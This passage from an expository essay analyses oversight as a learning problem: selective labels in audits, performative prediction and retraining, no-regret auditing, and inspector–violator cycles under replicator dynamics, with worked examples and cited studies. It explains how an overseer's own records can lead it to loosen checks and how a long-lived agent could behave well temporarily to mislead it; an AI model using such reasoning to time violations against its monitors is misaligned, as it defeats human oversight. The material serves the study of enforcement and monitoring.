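An overseer's threshold therefore determines what evidence it gets about where the threshold should be. In the last column of the table, the overseer flags about 20 cases in a thousand and finds 4.4 violations among them. The violations it finds make up 22 per cent of the cases it inspected and 0.44 per cent of all cases, but the true violation rate is 1 per cent.

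Suppose the overseer treats 0.44 per cent as the true violation rate. The formula then gives a threshold of 3.11, which catches only 29 per cent of violations. The overseer finds fewer violations than before, concludes that the rate has fallen again, and relaxes the threshold further. Over the next three revisions, the share of violations it catches drops to 22, 18 and 16 per cent, although the agent still violates at exactly 1 per cent. From the second revision on, the risk of detection is below the agent's break-even point of 0.25. An overseer that started at the right threshold has therefore made violations worthwhile for the agent just by trusting its own records.

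Dividing the number of violations found by the share caught would correct the error. But the overseer can't know that share without knowing how many violations score below the threshold, where it no longer looks. The audit office in the travel-expenses example avoided this problem by sampling claims it had already paid.

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, study insurers, who typically investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud and never those with the lowest. In their model, the chance that a claim is fraudulent depends on its characteristics, and the insurer has to learn how much weight to give each one. They prove that if the insurer's choices depend only on past observations, it can update its beliefs by the ordinary Bayesian formula, as if it had chosen claims at random. But an insurer that always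 picks the likeliest frauds never investigates some kinds of claim, and in their simulations it could fail to learn the true weights however long it continued. Picking claims at random, with probability proportional to the predicted risk, appeared to solve this. They only conjecture the general conditions under which learning succeeds, and they assume that the insurer's past investigations have no influence on who commits fraud.

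The US tax authority, the IRS, has long kept the audits it learns from separate from the audits it uses for enforcement. According to Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, it audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year to estimate total underpayment and train its risk model. It audits other returns because the model scores them as risky, but it does not train the model on the results. This keeps the model's choices from shaping its later training data, but it requires auditing many people who have done nothing wrong.

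Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both recover unpaid tax and estimate average misreporting. They replayed random audits from 2006 to 2014, letting an algorithm choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and giving it the results a year late. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, against $12.7 million for random choice, but its estimate of average misreporting was off by 16.4 per cent. Reserving a tenth of the audits for random picks cut this bias by a factor of more than 2.5, with no clear loss of revenue. A third method chose riskier returns with higher probability and weighted the results to compensate. It recovered $41.5 million with a bias of 0.4 per cent, but its estimates varied much more from run to run.

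Selective labels therefore did far more harm to the estimate than to the amount the audits caught. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the tax returns varied enough from year to year for the greedy algorithm to explore by accident, but warn that this may not hold in a larger population. Because the formula uses a logarithm, a 16 per cent error in a low base rate would shift the best threshold by only about 0.15. The danger is errors that reinforce themselves, as in the example of the relaxing overseer. Replaying old audits cannot fully show such a loop, because the taxpayers in the record could not react to the algorithm.

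Another remedy, studied in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), is to compare overseers who apply different rules. If one auditor examines claims above 55 and another examines those above 70, the first auditor's findings between 55 and 70 indicate what the second misses, as long as both receive similar claims. Calculating a rule's exact error rate this way requires assumptions that the paper calls too strong.

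### Retraining on conduct that reacts

Even an overseer with perfect records learns only what agents did under its previous threshold. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of this problem. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. The paper's examples include fraud detection, where fraudsters adapt to the detector, and crime forecasts, which direct police patrols that then deter the predicted crime.

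Let θ be the overseer's rule, which may be a single threshold or the many parameters of a statistical model. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises while θ is in force, and a loss function measures how badly a rule does on a case. The *performative risk* of a rule is its average loss on the cases it brings about. Most organisations *retrain* rather than try to minimise this risk directly. Each time new cases come in, they choose the rule that would have had the lowest average loss on the cases collected under the last rule. A rule is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same rule, and *performatively optimal* if no other rule has a lower performative risk.

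Whether retraining settles depends on three numbers:

- The *sensitivity*, ε, measures how strongly conduct reacts to the rule. If the rule moves by one unit, the distribution of cases moves by at most ε units. (The distance between two distributions is the average distance by which one would have to shift the cases to turn one into the other.)
- The *strong convexity*, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. When the curve is sharp, new data move the lowest point only a little.
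- The *smoothness*, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the rule or the data change.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining once from each of two starting rules gives results at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the starting rules were. Here ε bounds how far the agents move for a given change in the rule, and β/γ bounds how far the best rule moves for a given change in the agents. If ε is below γ/β, each round of retraining shrinks the distance to a single stable point by at least a constant factor, so the rule converges to that point.

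A map with one line is enough to show both outcomes. Suppose that each quarter's retraining turns the current threshold into

next threshold = c + b × current threshold

Here b is negative because a lenient threshold leads to more violations, and retraining on those violations produces a strict threshold. If the loss is half the squared error, β and γ both equal 1, so the condition of Perdomo and colleagues requires b to lie between −1 and 1.

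On the audit office's scale from 0 to 100, with b = −0.5 and c = 90, a cut-off of 70 leads to 55, then to 62.5, 58.75 and 60.6. Each swing is half as large as the one before, and the cut-off settles at 60. With b = −1.2 and c = 132, the office follows the same procedure no less carefully and the resting point is still 60, but each swing is a fifth larger than the last. From 70 the cut-off goes to 48, 74, 43, 81, 35, 90 and 24, and the next step would take it past the end of the scale. If the office caps the cut-off at 100, it then alternates between 100, where the office examines nothing, and 12, where it examines nearly everything.

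Near the resting point, the base-rate formula gives b = −s/(x(1 − x)), where x is the violation rate and s is the amount that raising the threshold by one unit adds to it. At a violation rate of 10 per cent, x(1 − x) is 0.09, so retraining settles if s is below 9 percentage points. An s of 4.5 points gives b = −0.5, and an s of 10.8 points gives b = −1.2. At a violation rate of 1 per cent, the limit is only about 1 point. In both cases, retraining no longer settles once an extra unit of threshold roughly doubles the violation rate.

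Agents that respond abruptly are the hardest to retrain against. In one example by Perdomo and colleagues, the rule is a number between 0 and 1 that should match an outcome, but the outcome is 1 whenever the rule is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, and no stable rule exists. The fully rational agent in the inspection game also responds abruptly, switching at an inspection rate of 0.25. No finite ε describes such a jump. A varied population is easier to retrain against. If agents' gains from a violation were spread evenly between 0 and 2, instead of all being 1, the violation rate would fall gradually from 1 to 0 as the inspection rate rose from 0 to 0.5.

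Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained a credit-scoring model. They used the records of 18,357 people from a public data set and let each simulated applicant adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look like a better risk. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the features were hard to adjust, but oscillated when they were easy to adjust. They also tried a lender that took one small step towards a better model each round instead of fully refitting it. This converged when the features were hard to adjust, although every setting tested made adjustment too easy for their proof to guarantee convergence. The simulated applicants responded by a formula, so these results support the mathematics but are weak evidence about real borrowers.

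Their condition is a worst-case guarantee. They show that if any one of the three assumptions fails, there are problems on which retraining never converges, though on others it may still converge. Their proof for the small-step version needed a stricter limit on ε, but *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) showed that γ/β is the exact limit there too. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still presents the original theorem as the basic result on retraining.

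The condition is also easier to meet when some of the data don't react. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the factor εβ/γ is multiplied by the fraction of the data that reacts. If half of the expense claims came from employees who ignored the cut-off, b = −1.2 would become −0.6, and the office's cut-off would settle after all. Honest people therefore help the overseer's threshold settle, as well as making less work for the overseer.

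### The stable rule and the best rule

A threshold that has stopped moving may still be a bad choice. In the table, a threshold of 2.29 gave the lowest expected loss for a violation rate of 1 per cent. Lowering it slightly would add almost no loss on the present mix of cases, because the loss curve is flat at its minimum. But if a lower threshold also deters some violations, each one prevented reduces the overseer's expected loss by about 5.6, the loss from a miss times the chance of one. The best threshold is then lower than the stable one. Retraining never finds it, because it compares thresholds on past cases and so doesn't count the violations that a lower threshold would deter.

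Whenever an overseer that has found the best threshold checks its own data, it will find that a more lenient threshold would have reduced its losses on those cases. If it loosens the threshold in response, it will lose the deterrent effect.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a forecaster who predicts a coin toss whose odds shift towards the forecast. The forecast differs from even odds by θ. The coin has its own bias μ, and the forecast adds εθ to it. The stable forecast is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the best one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. The stable forecast matches the resulting odds exactly. The best one overstates the coin's bias but makes the toss more predictable, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

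The loss here is small, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that when conduct isn't very sensitive, the stable rule and the best rule lie close together. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how strongly the loss depends on the data. But rules that are close together can still differ greatly in performative risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable rule has the highest performative risk, by an arbitrarily large margin. This can happen even when retraining is certain to converge, so an overseer could retrain steadily towards the worst rule available. It is unknown how often real enforcement resembles these problems, but they show that a steady threshold can't be taken as a sign of a good one.

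### Learning to audit by auditing

To find the best rule, an overseer has to learn how agents respond to rules it hasn't used yet, and it can do that only by trying some of them. Two papers from 2026 work out how much the overseer loses by experimenting.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models an agency that pays people according to what they report about themselves. One example is the US Supplemental Security Income programme, which pays monthly benefits only to applicants who claim less than $2,000 in countable assets. There are m possible types of applicant, and the agency chooses an audit rate for each type of report. It knows the payments, the penalties and the cost of an audit, but not how many applicants of each type there are, and the mix can change from round to round. Applicants see the audit rates and respond. Where several responses would be in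 their interest, Das, Yu and Zhang assume they choose the one worst for the agency.

One of their examples happens to use the same numbers as the running game. An applicant gains 1 by claiming to be of the higher-paid type, and loses 4 if an audit exposes the claim. When the audit rate crosses the break-even point of 0.25, applicants stop lying and the agency's payoff jumps from 0.25 to 1.875. Further audits only add costs, so the agency does best with an audit rate just above 0.25.

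The same reasoning makes the general problem manageable. There are infinitely many combinations of audit rates, but Das and colleagues show that the agency loses almost nothing by considering only the roughly m² combinations just beside a point where some type changes its response. The agency then runs the standard algorithm EXP3, which keeps a score for each candidate and picks high-scoring candidates more often. After each round, it updates the score of the candidate it just used, with a larger correction if it rarely uses that candidate.

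Over T rounds with n applicants each and m types of applicant, the agency's total regret is of order n√(T m² log m). The agency is therefore a no-regret learner, and running the algorithm four times as long halves its average regret per round. With ten types, and ignoring constants, the average regret per applicant is about 0.15 after 10,000 rounds and 0.015 after a million.

This kind of regret is more demanding than the ordinary regret defined in the first section, which takes the agents' past conduct as given and so, like retraining, leaves out deterrence. Das and colleagues compare the agency's results with what a fixed policy would have earned if the applicants had responded to that policy. An algorithm with low regret in this sense approaches the results of the best fixed policy, so it cannot get stuck at a stable policy with poor results.

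The agency in this model can calculate in advance where applicants will change their minds. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) considers a firm that can't. The firm screens applicants on features they can fake, such as income, and audits some of the claims. Each applicant has a *rent*, the amount saved by faking a qualification instead of earning it. Faking stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection times the loss if caught at least equals the rent. For a rent of 1 and a loss of 4, the break-even rate is again 0.25.

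The firm doesn't know the rents. In each round it sets its audit rates, a new applicant arrives and responds, and the firm observes only its own payoff. It never sees what an applicant whom it deterred would otherwise have done, which is the selective-labels problem again. How fast it can learn depends on how the rents are distributed. For a single feature that applicants can fake, the rates are:

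| Applicants' rents | Growth of total regret | Size after a million rounds, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | log T | 14 |
| Spread smoothly, with high rents no more common than low ones | √T | 1,000 |
| Clustered at many separate values | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

The logarithmic rate comes from earlier work that Ebrahimi and Franceschetti cite, where there is only one break-even point to find. With a smooth spread, the firm's payoff has a single peak as the audit rate rises, so the firm can compare two nearby rates to see which way to move. Clusters are harder because each one produces a sudden jump in compliance, and the firm learns little from one jump about the others. In the worst case that Ebrahimi and Franceschetti construct, there are 100 clusters for a million rounds. One cluster is very slightly better for the firm than the others, and the firm has to test them all.

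The guarantee weakens as the number of features grows. For m features, it is of order T^((m+1)/(m+2)), ignoring smaller factors. That is T^(3/4) for two features and T^0.9 for eight, which is hardly better than not learning at all. The proof that this exponent is the best possible covers only the case of one feature, so a better method may exist for several.

Both papers assume that agents know the current audit policy and respond to it fully in the same round. Perdomo and colleagues similarly assume that the distribution of cases depends only on the current rule. These assumptions are reasonable when the overseer publishes its audit rates and keeps to them. They poorly describe agents that learn by trial and adjust gradually, or long-lived agents that behave well for a while to mislead the overseer.

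The assumption matters because these algorithms score a policy by what happens while it is in force. Suppose an overseer has inspected at a rate of 0.50 for a long time and now tries 0.10 for a single round. The agent from the previous section, which tries the forbidden action once in 20 rounds, needs about 200 rounds to learn that violations have become profitable. In the trial round it almost certainly complies, so the algorithm records full compliance with a fifth of the usual inspections and starts to favour the lower rate. When violations later increase, the algorithm attributes them to whatever rate it is using by then. To measure the agent's real response, the overseer would have to keep each candidate policy in place for a few hundred rounds before scoring it. With ten types, Das and colleagues' method has 100 candidates, so testing each for 200 rounds would take 20,000 rounds.

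## Why two learners of similar speed cycle

An agent that takes a few hundred rounds to notice a new inspection rate is still responding to the old rate when the overseer judges the new one. If the overseer also learns gradually, its response to the agent lags too. Each side then adjusts to behaviour that the other is already changing, and the behaviour of both tends to cycle.

The standard model of this is *replicator dynamics*, a learning rule in continuous time under which a choice grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average. For the inspection game, it gives two equations:

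x′ = x(1 − x)(g − py)

y′ = y(1 − y)(rx − k)

x′ and y′ are the speeds at which the violation rate and the inspection rate change. The last bracket in each equation comes from the first section: g − py is the average net gain from a violation, and rx − k is the average net gain from an inspection. The factor x(1 − x) is zero when everybody or nobody violates, because a choice that nobody makes cannot spread by imitation.

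The equations fit two situations. Ishikawa and Fontanari derive them for large populations of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful colleagues. *Coupled Replicator Equations*, a study of reinforcement learners, obtains equations of the same form for two individual players who learn from their payoffs and forget nothing. For an individual agent, the *log-odds* of violating, ln(x/(1 − x)), rise by g − py per unit of time. The agent keeps a running total of how much more it would have earned by violating than by complying, and violates more often as the total grows. It therefore has to know what a violation would have earned even when it complies, which an agent that sees only its own penalties cannot know.

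A unit of time lasts more rounds when the players learn more slowly. If each round adds only a tenth of its payoff difference to the total, one unit lasts ten rounds.

### Four phases

With g = 1, p = 4, k = 1 and r = 5, violations increase whenever the inspection rate is below 0.25, and inspections increase whenever the violation rate is above 0.20. These two thresholds divide the cycle into four phases. The table shows a cycle in which violations peak at 0.40.

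| Phase | Violation rate | Inspection rate | Time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations are common, inspections still rare | rises from 0.20 to 0.40 | rises from 0.09 to 0.25 | 2.1 |
| Violations are common, inspections frequent | falls from 0.40 to 0.20 | rises from 0.25 to 0.48 | 1.7 |
| Violations are rare, inspections still frequent | falls from 0.20 to 0.07 | falls from 0.48 to 0.25 | 2.2 |
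| Violations are rare, inspections rare | rises from 0.07 to 0.20 | falls from 0.25 to 0.09 | 2.8 |

In the top row, the overseer has begun to find violations worth catching, but it still inspects so seldom that the agent gains by violating. Once it inspects more than a quarter of the time, the agent violates less. The overseer keeps increasing its inspections while violations remain above 0.20, even as they fall. Below 0.20, most inspections find nothing and the overseer inspects less, but checks are still frequent enough that the agent keeps reducing its violations. Eventually inspections become so rare that the agent gains by violating again. Violations then rise, but the overseer continues to cut inspections because violations are still too rare to make inspecting worthwhile.

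Inspections therefore peak a quarter of a cycle after violations do. The violation rate is exactly 0.20 both when the overseer inspects most and when the overseer inspects least. Someone who compared only those two moments would conclude that inspections have no effect.

### Why the orbits close

The two equations leave one quantity unchanged:

V = k ln x + (r − k) ln(1 − x) + g ln y + (p − g) ln(1 − y)

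To check this, we differentiate V with respect to time. The two terms in x contribute (k − rx)(g − py), and the two terms in y contribute (rx − k)(g − py). These sum to zero, so V stays constant.

V is like a hill with the mixed equilibrium at the top, where its value is −4.75 in the running game. The two rates move around the hill at a constant height, repeating the same path, or *orbit*, forever without climbing towards the equilibrium or moving further down. If an outside event, such as a strike among the inspectors, moves the rates to a different height, they stay at that height after the event ends.

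The size of the swings therefore depends on where the players start.

| Start (violations, inspections) | Range of the violation rate | Range of the inspection rate | Length of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very close to (0.20, 0.25) | about 0.20 | about 0.25 | 8.1 time units |
| (0.40, 0.25) | 0.07 to 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.48 | 8.8 |
| (0.50, 0.50) | 0.02 to 0.58 | 0.03 to 0.67 | 10.4 |

The smallest cycles last 2π/√(kg(r − k)(p − g)/(rp)), which here is 2π/√0.6. Larger cycles last longer because the rates change slowly when close to 0.

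Andreozzi (2002), in *Oscillations in the Enforcement of Law*, applied replicator dynamics to law enforcement and found that oscillations are likely and that the average frequency of violations equals its equilibrium value. Over a full cycle, the overseer's log-odds of inspecting return to their starting value. They change at the rate rx − k, so this rate must average zero over the cycle. The average of x is therefore k/r, the equilibrium value, which does not depend on the penalty.

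Andreozzi was also answering Holler's objection that it is unclear why either side would risk mixing. At the mixed equilibrium, each side expects a payoff of no more than 0, which the agent could secure by always complying and the inspector by never inspecting. Andreozzi found that the average violation rate stays the same even if some players on both sides always play safe. For example, if a tenth of the agents never violate, the others violate 22 per cent of the time on average, which keeps the overall rate at 20 per cent.

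Andreozzi extends the result to all learning rules under which choices with higher payoffs spread. The oscillations carry over easily, but the argument for the average requires the response to be proportional to the payoff difference. If an overseer cuts inspections twice as fast after a given loss as it raises them after an equal gain, the increases and cuts must still balance over a full cycle. They can balance only if the violation rate spends more time above 0.20 than below it, or goes further above it than below. The long-run average violation rate is therefore higher than k/r for any overseer that is quicker to cut inspections than to restore them.

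### Recurrence in general

Learners other than imitators also cycle. In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove a similar result for a large family of no-regret learners known as Follow the Regularized Leader. Such a player adds up what each of its actions would have earned so far. It then chooses the mixture of actions with the highest total after subtracting a penalty for concentrating too heavily on one action. This penalty, the *regulariser*, keeps the player from switching entirely to an action that is only slightly ahead. It is part of the learning rule and is unrelated to the overseer's penalty p.

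An entropy-based regulariser produces replicator dynamics, while a quadratic one lets a player drop an action completely and take it up again later. The two players may use different regularisers.

These learning rules are good by the usual standard, which is regret. In continuous time, the total regret of a player using one never exceeds a fixed number, whatever its opponent does. If an agent in the inspection game starts at even odds and follows replicator dynamics, its total regret stays at or below ln 2, or about 0.69, which is less than the gain from one undetected violation. After 100 units of time, its average regret is below 0.007.

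Yet when two such players meet in a *zero-sum game*, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, they generally do not settle. If the game has an *interior* equilibrium, where each side plays all of its actions some of the time, play from almost every starting point keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began, a pattern called *recurrence*. We therefore cannot tell from low regret whether behaviour is stable.

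We can see both ingredients of the proof in the running game by drawing a map with the agent's log-odds of violating on the horizontal axis and the overseer's log-odds of inspecting on the vertical axis. The agent's log-odds change at the rate g − py, which depends only on the overseer, so all points at the same height move sideways at the same speed. Likewise, the overseer's log-odds change at the rate rx − k, which depends only on the agent, so all points in the same column move up or down at the same speed. A patch of starting points can therefore slide and slant, like a pack of cards pushed from the side, but its area never changes. Its points cannot all converge to the equilibrium, because that would shrink the patch to a point.

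The constant of motion keeps each orbit at its own height on the hill, and so within a bounded part of the map. Without that bound, the patch could preserve its area and still drift away forever. Poincaré showed in 1890 that a patch that keeps its area while moving around a bounded region must eventually overlap a place it has already been, and that almost every point in it returns close to its start infinitely often. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that both properties hold for any number of actions, with volume in place of area.

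The inspection game is not zero-sum, since both sides get 0 if the agent complies and the overseer stays at home, and both could gain from the tacit bargain described in the second section. But it becomes zero-sum after two changes that preserve the conflict:

1. Multiply the overseer's payoffs by p/r = 0.8. On average, the agent now gets x − 4xy and the overseer gets 4xy − 0.8y, so the terms that depend on both rates cancel out.
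2. Add 0.8y to the agent's payoff and subtract x from the overseer's. The two payoffs now sum to zero.

After these changes, the agent's payoff for a violation is −2.2 if inspected and 1 if not, and its payoff for compliance is 0.8 if inspected and 0 if not. The overseer's payoffs are the negatives of the agent's.

The amounts added in step 2 depend only on what the other side does, so they don't change the payoff differences between a player's own actions. These learners respond only to those differences, so the path of play stays exactly the same. Multiplying the overseer's payoffs by 0.8 does change the path, because it makes the overseer learn more slowly, but Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that play is still recurrent after this kind of rescaling. The transformation also explains why the learners never find the tacit bargain, because the mutual gain comes entirely from the amounts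 that step 2 adds or removes, and the learners don't respond to those amounts.

Both rates can settle when the game has no interior equilibrium. If the penalty were 0.5, for example, the agent would gain from a violation even when inspected. It would learn to violate every time, and the overseer would learn to inspect every time. More generally, the players abandon the actions that appear in no equilibrium and may go on cycling among the rest. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) illustrates this with matching pennies, the coin game from the second section. With only heads and tails, play follows closed orbits. If one player also has a third option that appears in no equilibrium, that option dies out and play approaches the orbits of the ordinary game.

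### More actions and unpredictable paths

When a single rate describes each side's behavior, play that recurs repeats exactly. If the overseer instead chooses among three thresholds and the agent among three intensities, their behavior can vary in more ways, and play can return near its starting point without following a regular path in between.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, demonstrated this with rock–paper–scissors. Both players learn by replicator dynamics, and a tie gives one player a small gain and the other an equal loss. All simulated paths are regular when ties are worth nothing. When a tie is worth half as much as a win, tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially in four of the five cases for which the paper lists growth rates. In the fastest case, the difference doubles about every 11 units of time. Regular and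 chaotic paths lie so close together that an observer cannot tell in advance which kind a given start produces.

This chaos arises in continuous time, so coarse learning steps do not cause it. It requires at least four independent quantities that change over time, and two players with three actions each have four. The inspection game has only two, x and y, so it cannot become chaotic in this way unless the players get more options or each keep track of more than one total.

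A player can exploit a regular cycle, unlike a chaotic one, by extrapolating it. Sato and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos, where neither can predict the other. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) observed persistent cycles in the laboratory, so people are evidently not always that sophisticated.

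### Learning in rounds

Real overseers revise their policies at intervals, such as after a batch of audits or at the end of a quarter. The *multiplicative weights* rule is the counterpart of replicator dynamics for separate rounds. After each round, a player multiplies the weight of each action by a factor that grows with that action's payoff, then chooses actions with probability proportional to their weights. In the running game, each player adds the payoff difference, times a fixed step size, to the log-odds.

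Even small steps turn the closed orbits into outward spirals. On the map of log-odds, each closed orbit bulges outwards everywhere, like an egg. The players take each step in a straight line, in the direction the orbit is heading at that point, so the step ends slightly outside the orbit on which it began. The next step starts from this larger orbit and ends on one that is larger still.

With a step size of 0.1, a small cycle in the running game takes about 81 rounds, and each cycle is about 28 per cent wider than the last. With a step size of 0.01, a cycle takes about 811 rounds, and each is 2.5 per cent wider than the last. A smaller constant step size slows the growth but never stops it.

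Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that when both players use multiplicative weights in a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, play moves away from the equilibrium and towards the *boundary*, where at least one action has a probability of 0. Their result extends to other regularised learners, to players with different step sizes and to step sizes that decrease over time. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, reached the same conclusion for any constant step size and noted that some researchers had expected the rule to behave like replicator dynamics. According to *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020), play in almost all zero-sum games approaches the boundary and fluctuates there instead of staying reasonably close to the equilibrium.

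At the boundary in the inspection game, the agent always complies or always violates, and the overseer always inspects or never does. When the two learners are far out on the spiral, the violation rate stays nearly 0 for long stretches, then rises to nearly 1 in short bursts. After a quiet stretch, the overseer may well believe it has solved the problem.

The multiplicative weights rule above uses each action's average payoff against the opponent's mixed strategy, but players more often see only the opponent's actual moves. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) analyses this harder case and finds that behaviour concentrates around pairs of strategies in which each player is almost certain to choose one particular action, whereas the equilibrium calls for randomising. In a simulated game with ten actions per player, a player's total regret grew roughly with the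 square root of the number of rounds, so its average regret shrank even though the players were far from equilibrium.

The extreme case is the fictitious play of the second section, which is Follow the Regularized Leader without the regulariser. The agent violates whenever its running total favours violating, and complies otherwise. Suppose that both sides start without a record and play safe whenever they are indifferent. After an isolated round at the start with no violation or inspection, the stretches with neither last 23, 42 and 55 rounds. After 225 rounds, the agent has violated 45 times, exactly 20 per cent. The overseer has inspected 72 times, or 32 per cent, still above its equilibrium rate of 25 per cent.

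Each side's estimate of the other settles because each new round counts for less in a plain average. The moves never settle, and the runs of identical moves grow longer. Over many such runs, the number of catches in this game also approaches the equilibrium figure of five per hundred rounds, so the patterns distort the count only in shorter records. A player who follows replicator dynamics has no such settling estimate, because the running total it acts on keeps cycling.

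All of these learners remember everything they have seen. According to *Coupled Replicator Equations*, when players gradually forget, volume generally shrinks instead of staying constant. Forgetting is therefore one way to damp the oscillation and let play settle, although in games with more actions play can also approach a fixed cycle or become chaotic.

### When chance ends the cycle

Replicator dynamics describes infinitely large populations. In the finite populations that Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated, crime usually died out permanently under both very high and very low penalties (see the first section), and the shape of the orbits explains both results.

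A heavier penalty leaves the average violation rate unchanged but makes the swings larger. In the running game, the violation rate in a cycle that starts at (0.50, 0.50) ranges from 2 to 58 per cent. Doubling the penalty to 8 widens the range to between 0.25 and 76 per cent. Among 1,000 citizens, a rate of 2 per cent means 20 offenders, who are unlikely to disappear all at once, but at 0.25 per cent there are only two or three, and a few unlucky encounters with inspectors can remove them. At a penalty of 40, the lowest rate would be about three in a trillion, so in any actual population violations would have stopped long before the rate fell that far.

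Ishikawa and Fontanari point out that an authority that wants to limit the worst outbreak of crime should avoid raising the penalty. A higher penalty makes it possible for crime to die out by chance, but it also makes the peaks in crime higher while the cycle continues.

When the penalty is light, the agent stops violating only if inspection is almost certain. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 1.1, the equilibrium inspection rate is 0.91, and the orbit passes close to a rate of 1. There, the last inspector who does not inspect can be lost by chance. From then on everyone inspects, because there is no non-inspecting colleague left to copy, and crime slowly disappears. This success depends on inspectors never considering stopping, even though they keep losing money on useless inspections.

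The starting point also affects how wide the orbit is. For their main comparison of penalties, Ishikawa and Fontanari started every simulation with half of the citizens committing crimes and half of the inspectors inspecting. Under a very high penalty, the equilibrium inspection rate is close to zero, so this start is far from equilibrium and produces an especially wide orbit. A town that was near its equilibrium when the penalty rose would start on a smaller orbit. The simulations show that the penalty can affect how the cycle ends, but the simulated probabilities are a poor guide to how much a heavier penalty would achieve elsewhere.

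When inspectors are extremely scarce, the penalty becomes irrelevant again. In this model, a small group of inspectors changes its behaviour much faster than a large group of citizens, because each inspector is more often chosen at random to reconsider. If crime starts below k/r, inspecting brings a loss, so all the inspectors soon stop and eventually every citizen commits crime. If it starts above k/r, all the inspectors soon inspect, and crime dies out. Starting with less crime therefore produces the worse outcome. The most extreme simulations had only two inspectors for 1,000 citizens, and Ishikawa and Fontanari say that chance effects were then too strong to explain the results cleanly.

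A pair of learners may also leave the cycle permanently, even without chance events, if one side can stop taking part. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, model AI developers who choose between safe products and cheaper unsafe ones, and users who choose whether to adopt them. Users can pay for reports from investigative media, rely on free reports that are no more accurate than a coin toss, or ignore both. Paid reports make safe development worthwhile, but users then stop paying for them and unsafe products return.

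This cycle persisted when half of the developers started out safe, but when only 45 per cent did, it collapsed until no user adopted anything and no developer built safely. In a systematic search of more than a million starting points, 38.6 per cent led to this collapse. The inspection game has no such trap, because in every cell of its payoff table one side gains by switching. In the media model, cooperation regularly recovered in versions with finite populations and occasional random experiments, even when everyone started in the collapsed state.

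The cost of checking can determine which of these outcomes occurs. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model in which users interact repeatedly with the same developer and can monitor it at a cost. When user strategies started in equal proportions, a low monitoring cost led to safe products. A cost of 0.5 per check, against a benefit of 4 from a safe product, produced cycles of trust and exploitation, and a cost of 1 led users to abandon the technology.

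### Why a good average can mislead

In replicator dynamics, the violation rate, the inspection rate, the number of catches and both sides' payoffs all average out to their equilibrium values over a full cycle.

This remains true for the widest cycles, in which both rates are almost always close to 0 or 1. Suppose one such cycle in the running game takes 100 rounds. For the first 60, the agent complies and the overseer does not inspect. For the next 15, the agent violates every time and the overseer still does not inspect. For the next 5, the agent keeps violating and the overseer catches every violation. For the last 20, the overseer keeps inspecting, but the agent has stopped violating. These totals match the ones the first section gave for 100 encounters at the equilibrium.

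Whether the difference matters depends on how harm grows with the violation rate. If each violation does the same damage regardless of the others, a cycle does no more harm than a steady rate with the same average. But a river that copes with small discharges may not survive a large one. If harm equals the square of the violation rate, a steady rate of 0.20 causes harm of 0.04 per round. A rate that is 0 half the time and 0.40 the other half has the same average, but its harm alternates between 0 and 0.16 and averages 0.08 per round, twice that of the steady rate.

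The smooth cycles also cause more harm than the steady rate. The one that peaks at 0.40 causes about a third more, the one that starts at (0.50, 0.50) causes 92 per cent more, and the widest causes five times as much. If harm levels off as violations become common, however, cycles do less harm than a steady rate. Sato and colleagues make a similar point about the players, whose average payoff in a chaotic game equals the equilibrium payoff but varies more from step to step. A player who dislikes risk would therefore prefer the equilibrium.

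Even the averages are less reliable when players learn in large steps. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* contrasts the recurrent chaos that Sato and colleagues described with chaos among learners who use fixed step sizes and whose interests largely coincide. These learners can have large regret, and their average results are worse than at the equilibrium.

To tell whether it is in a cycle, an overseer therefore needs to know when it made its findings as well as how many it made. In the 100-round example, four reports of 25 rounds each, starting with the quiet stretch, would show violation rates of 0, 0, 60 and 20 per cent instead of a steady 20 per cent.

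## Cycles measured in experiments and in law enforcement

Experimenters can record every choice both sides make, in order, which few enforcement agencies can do. Cycles are still hard to see in these records because people choose erratically and the rates of each choice drift up and down even when no one is learning.

If players mix independently at their equilibrium rates, however, a group moves from one state to another as often as it moves back, so clockwise and counterclockwise turns cancel out over a long record. Learners in the inspection game cycle in only one direction, with inspections peaking after violations. Researchers therefore count the turns in each direction and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

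### Rock–paper–scissors in the laboratory

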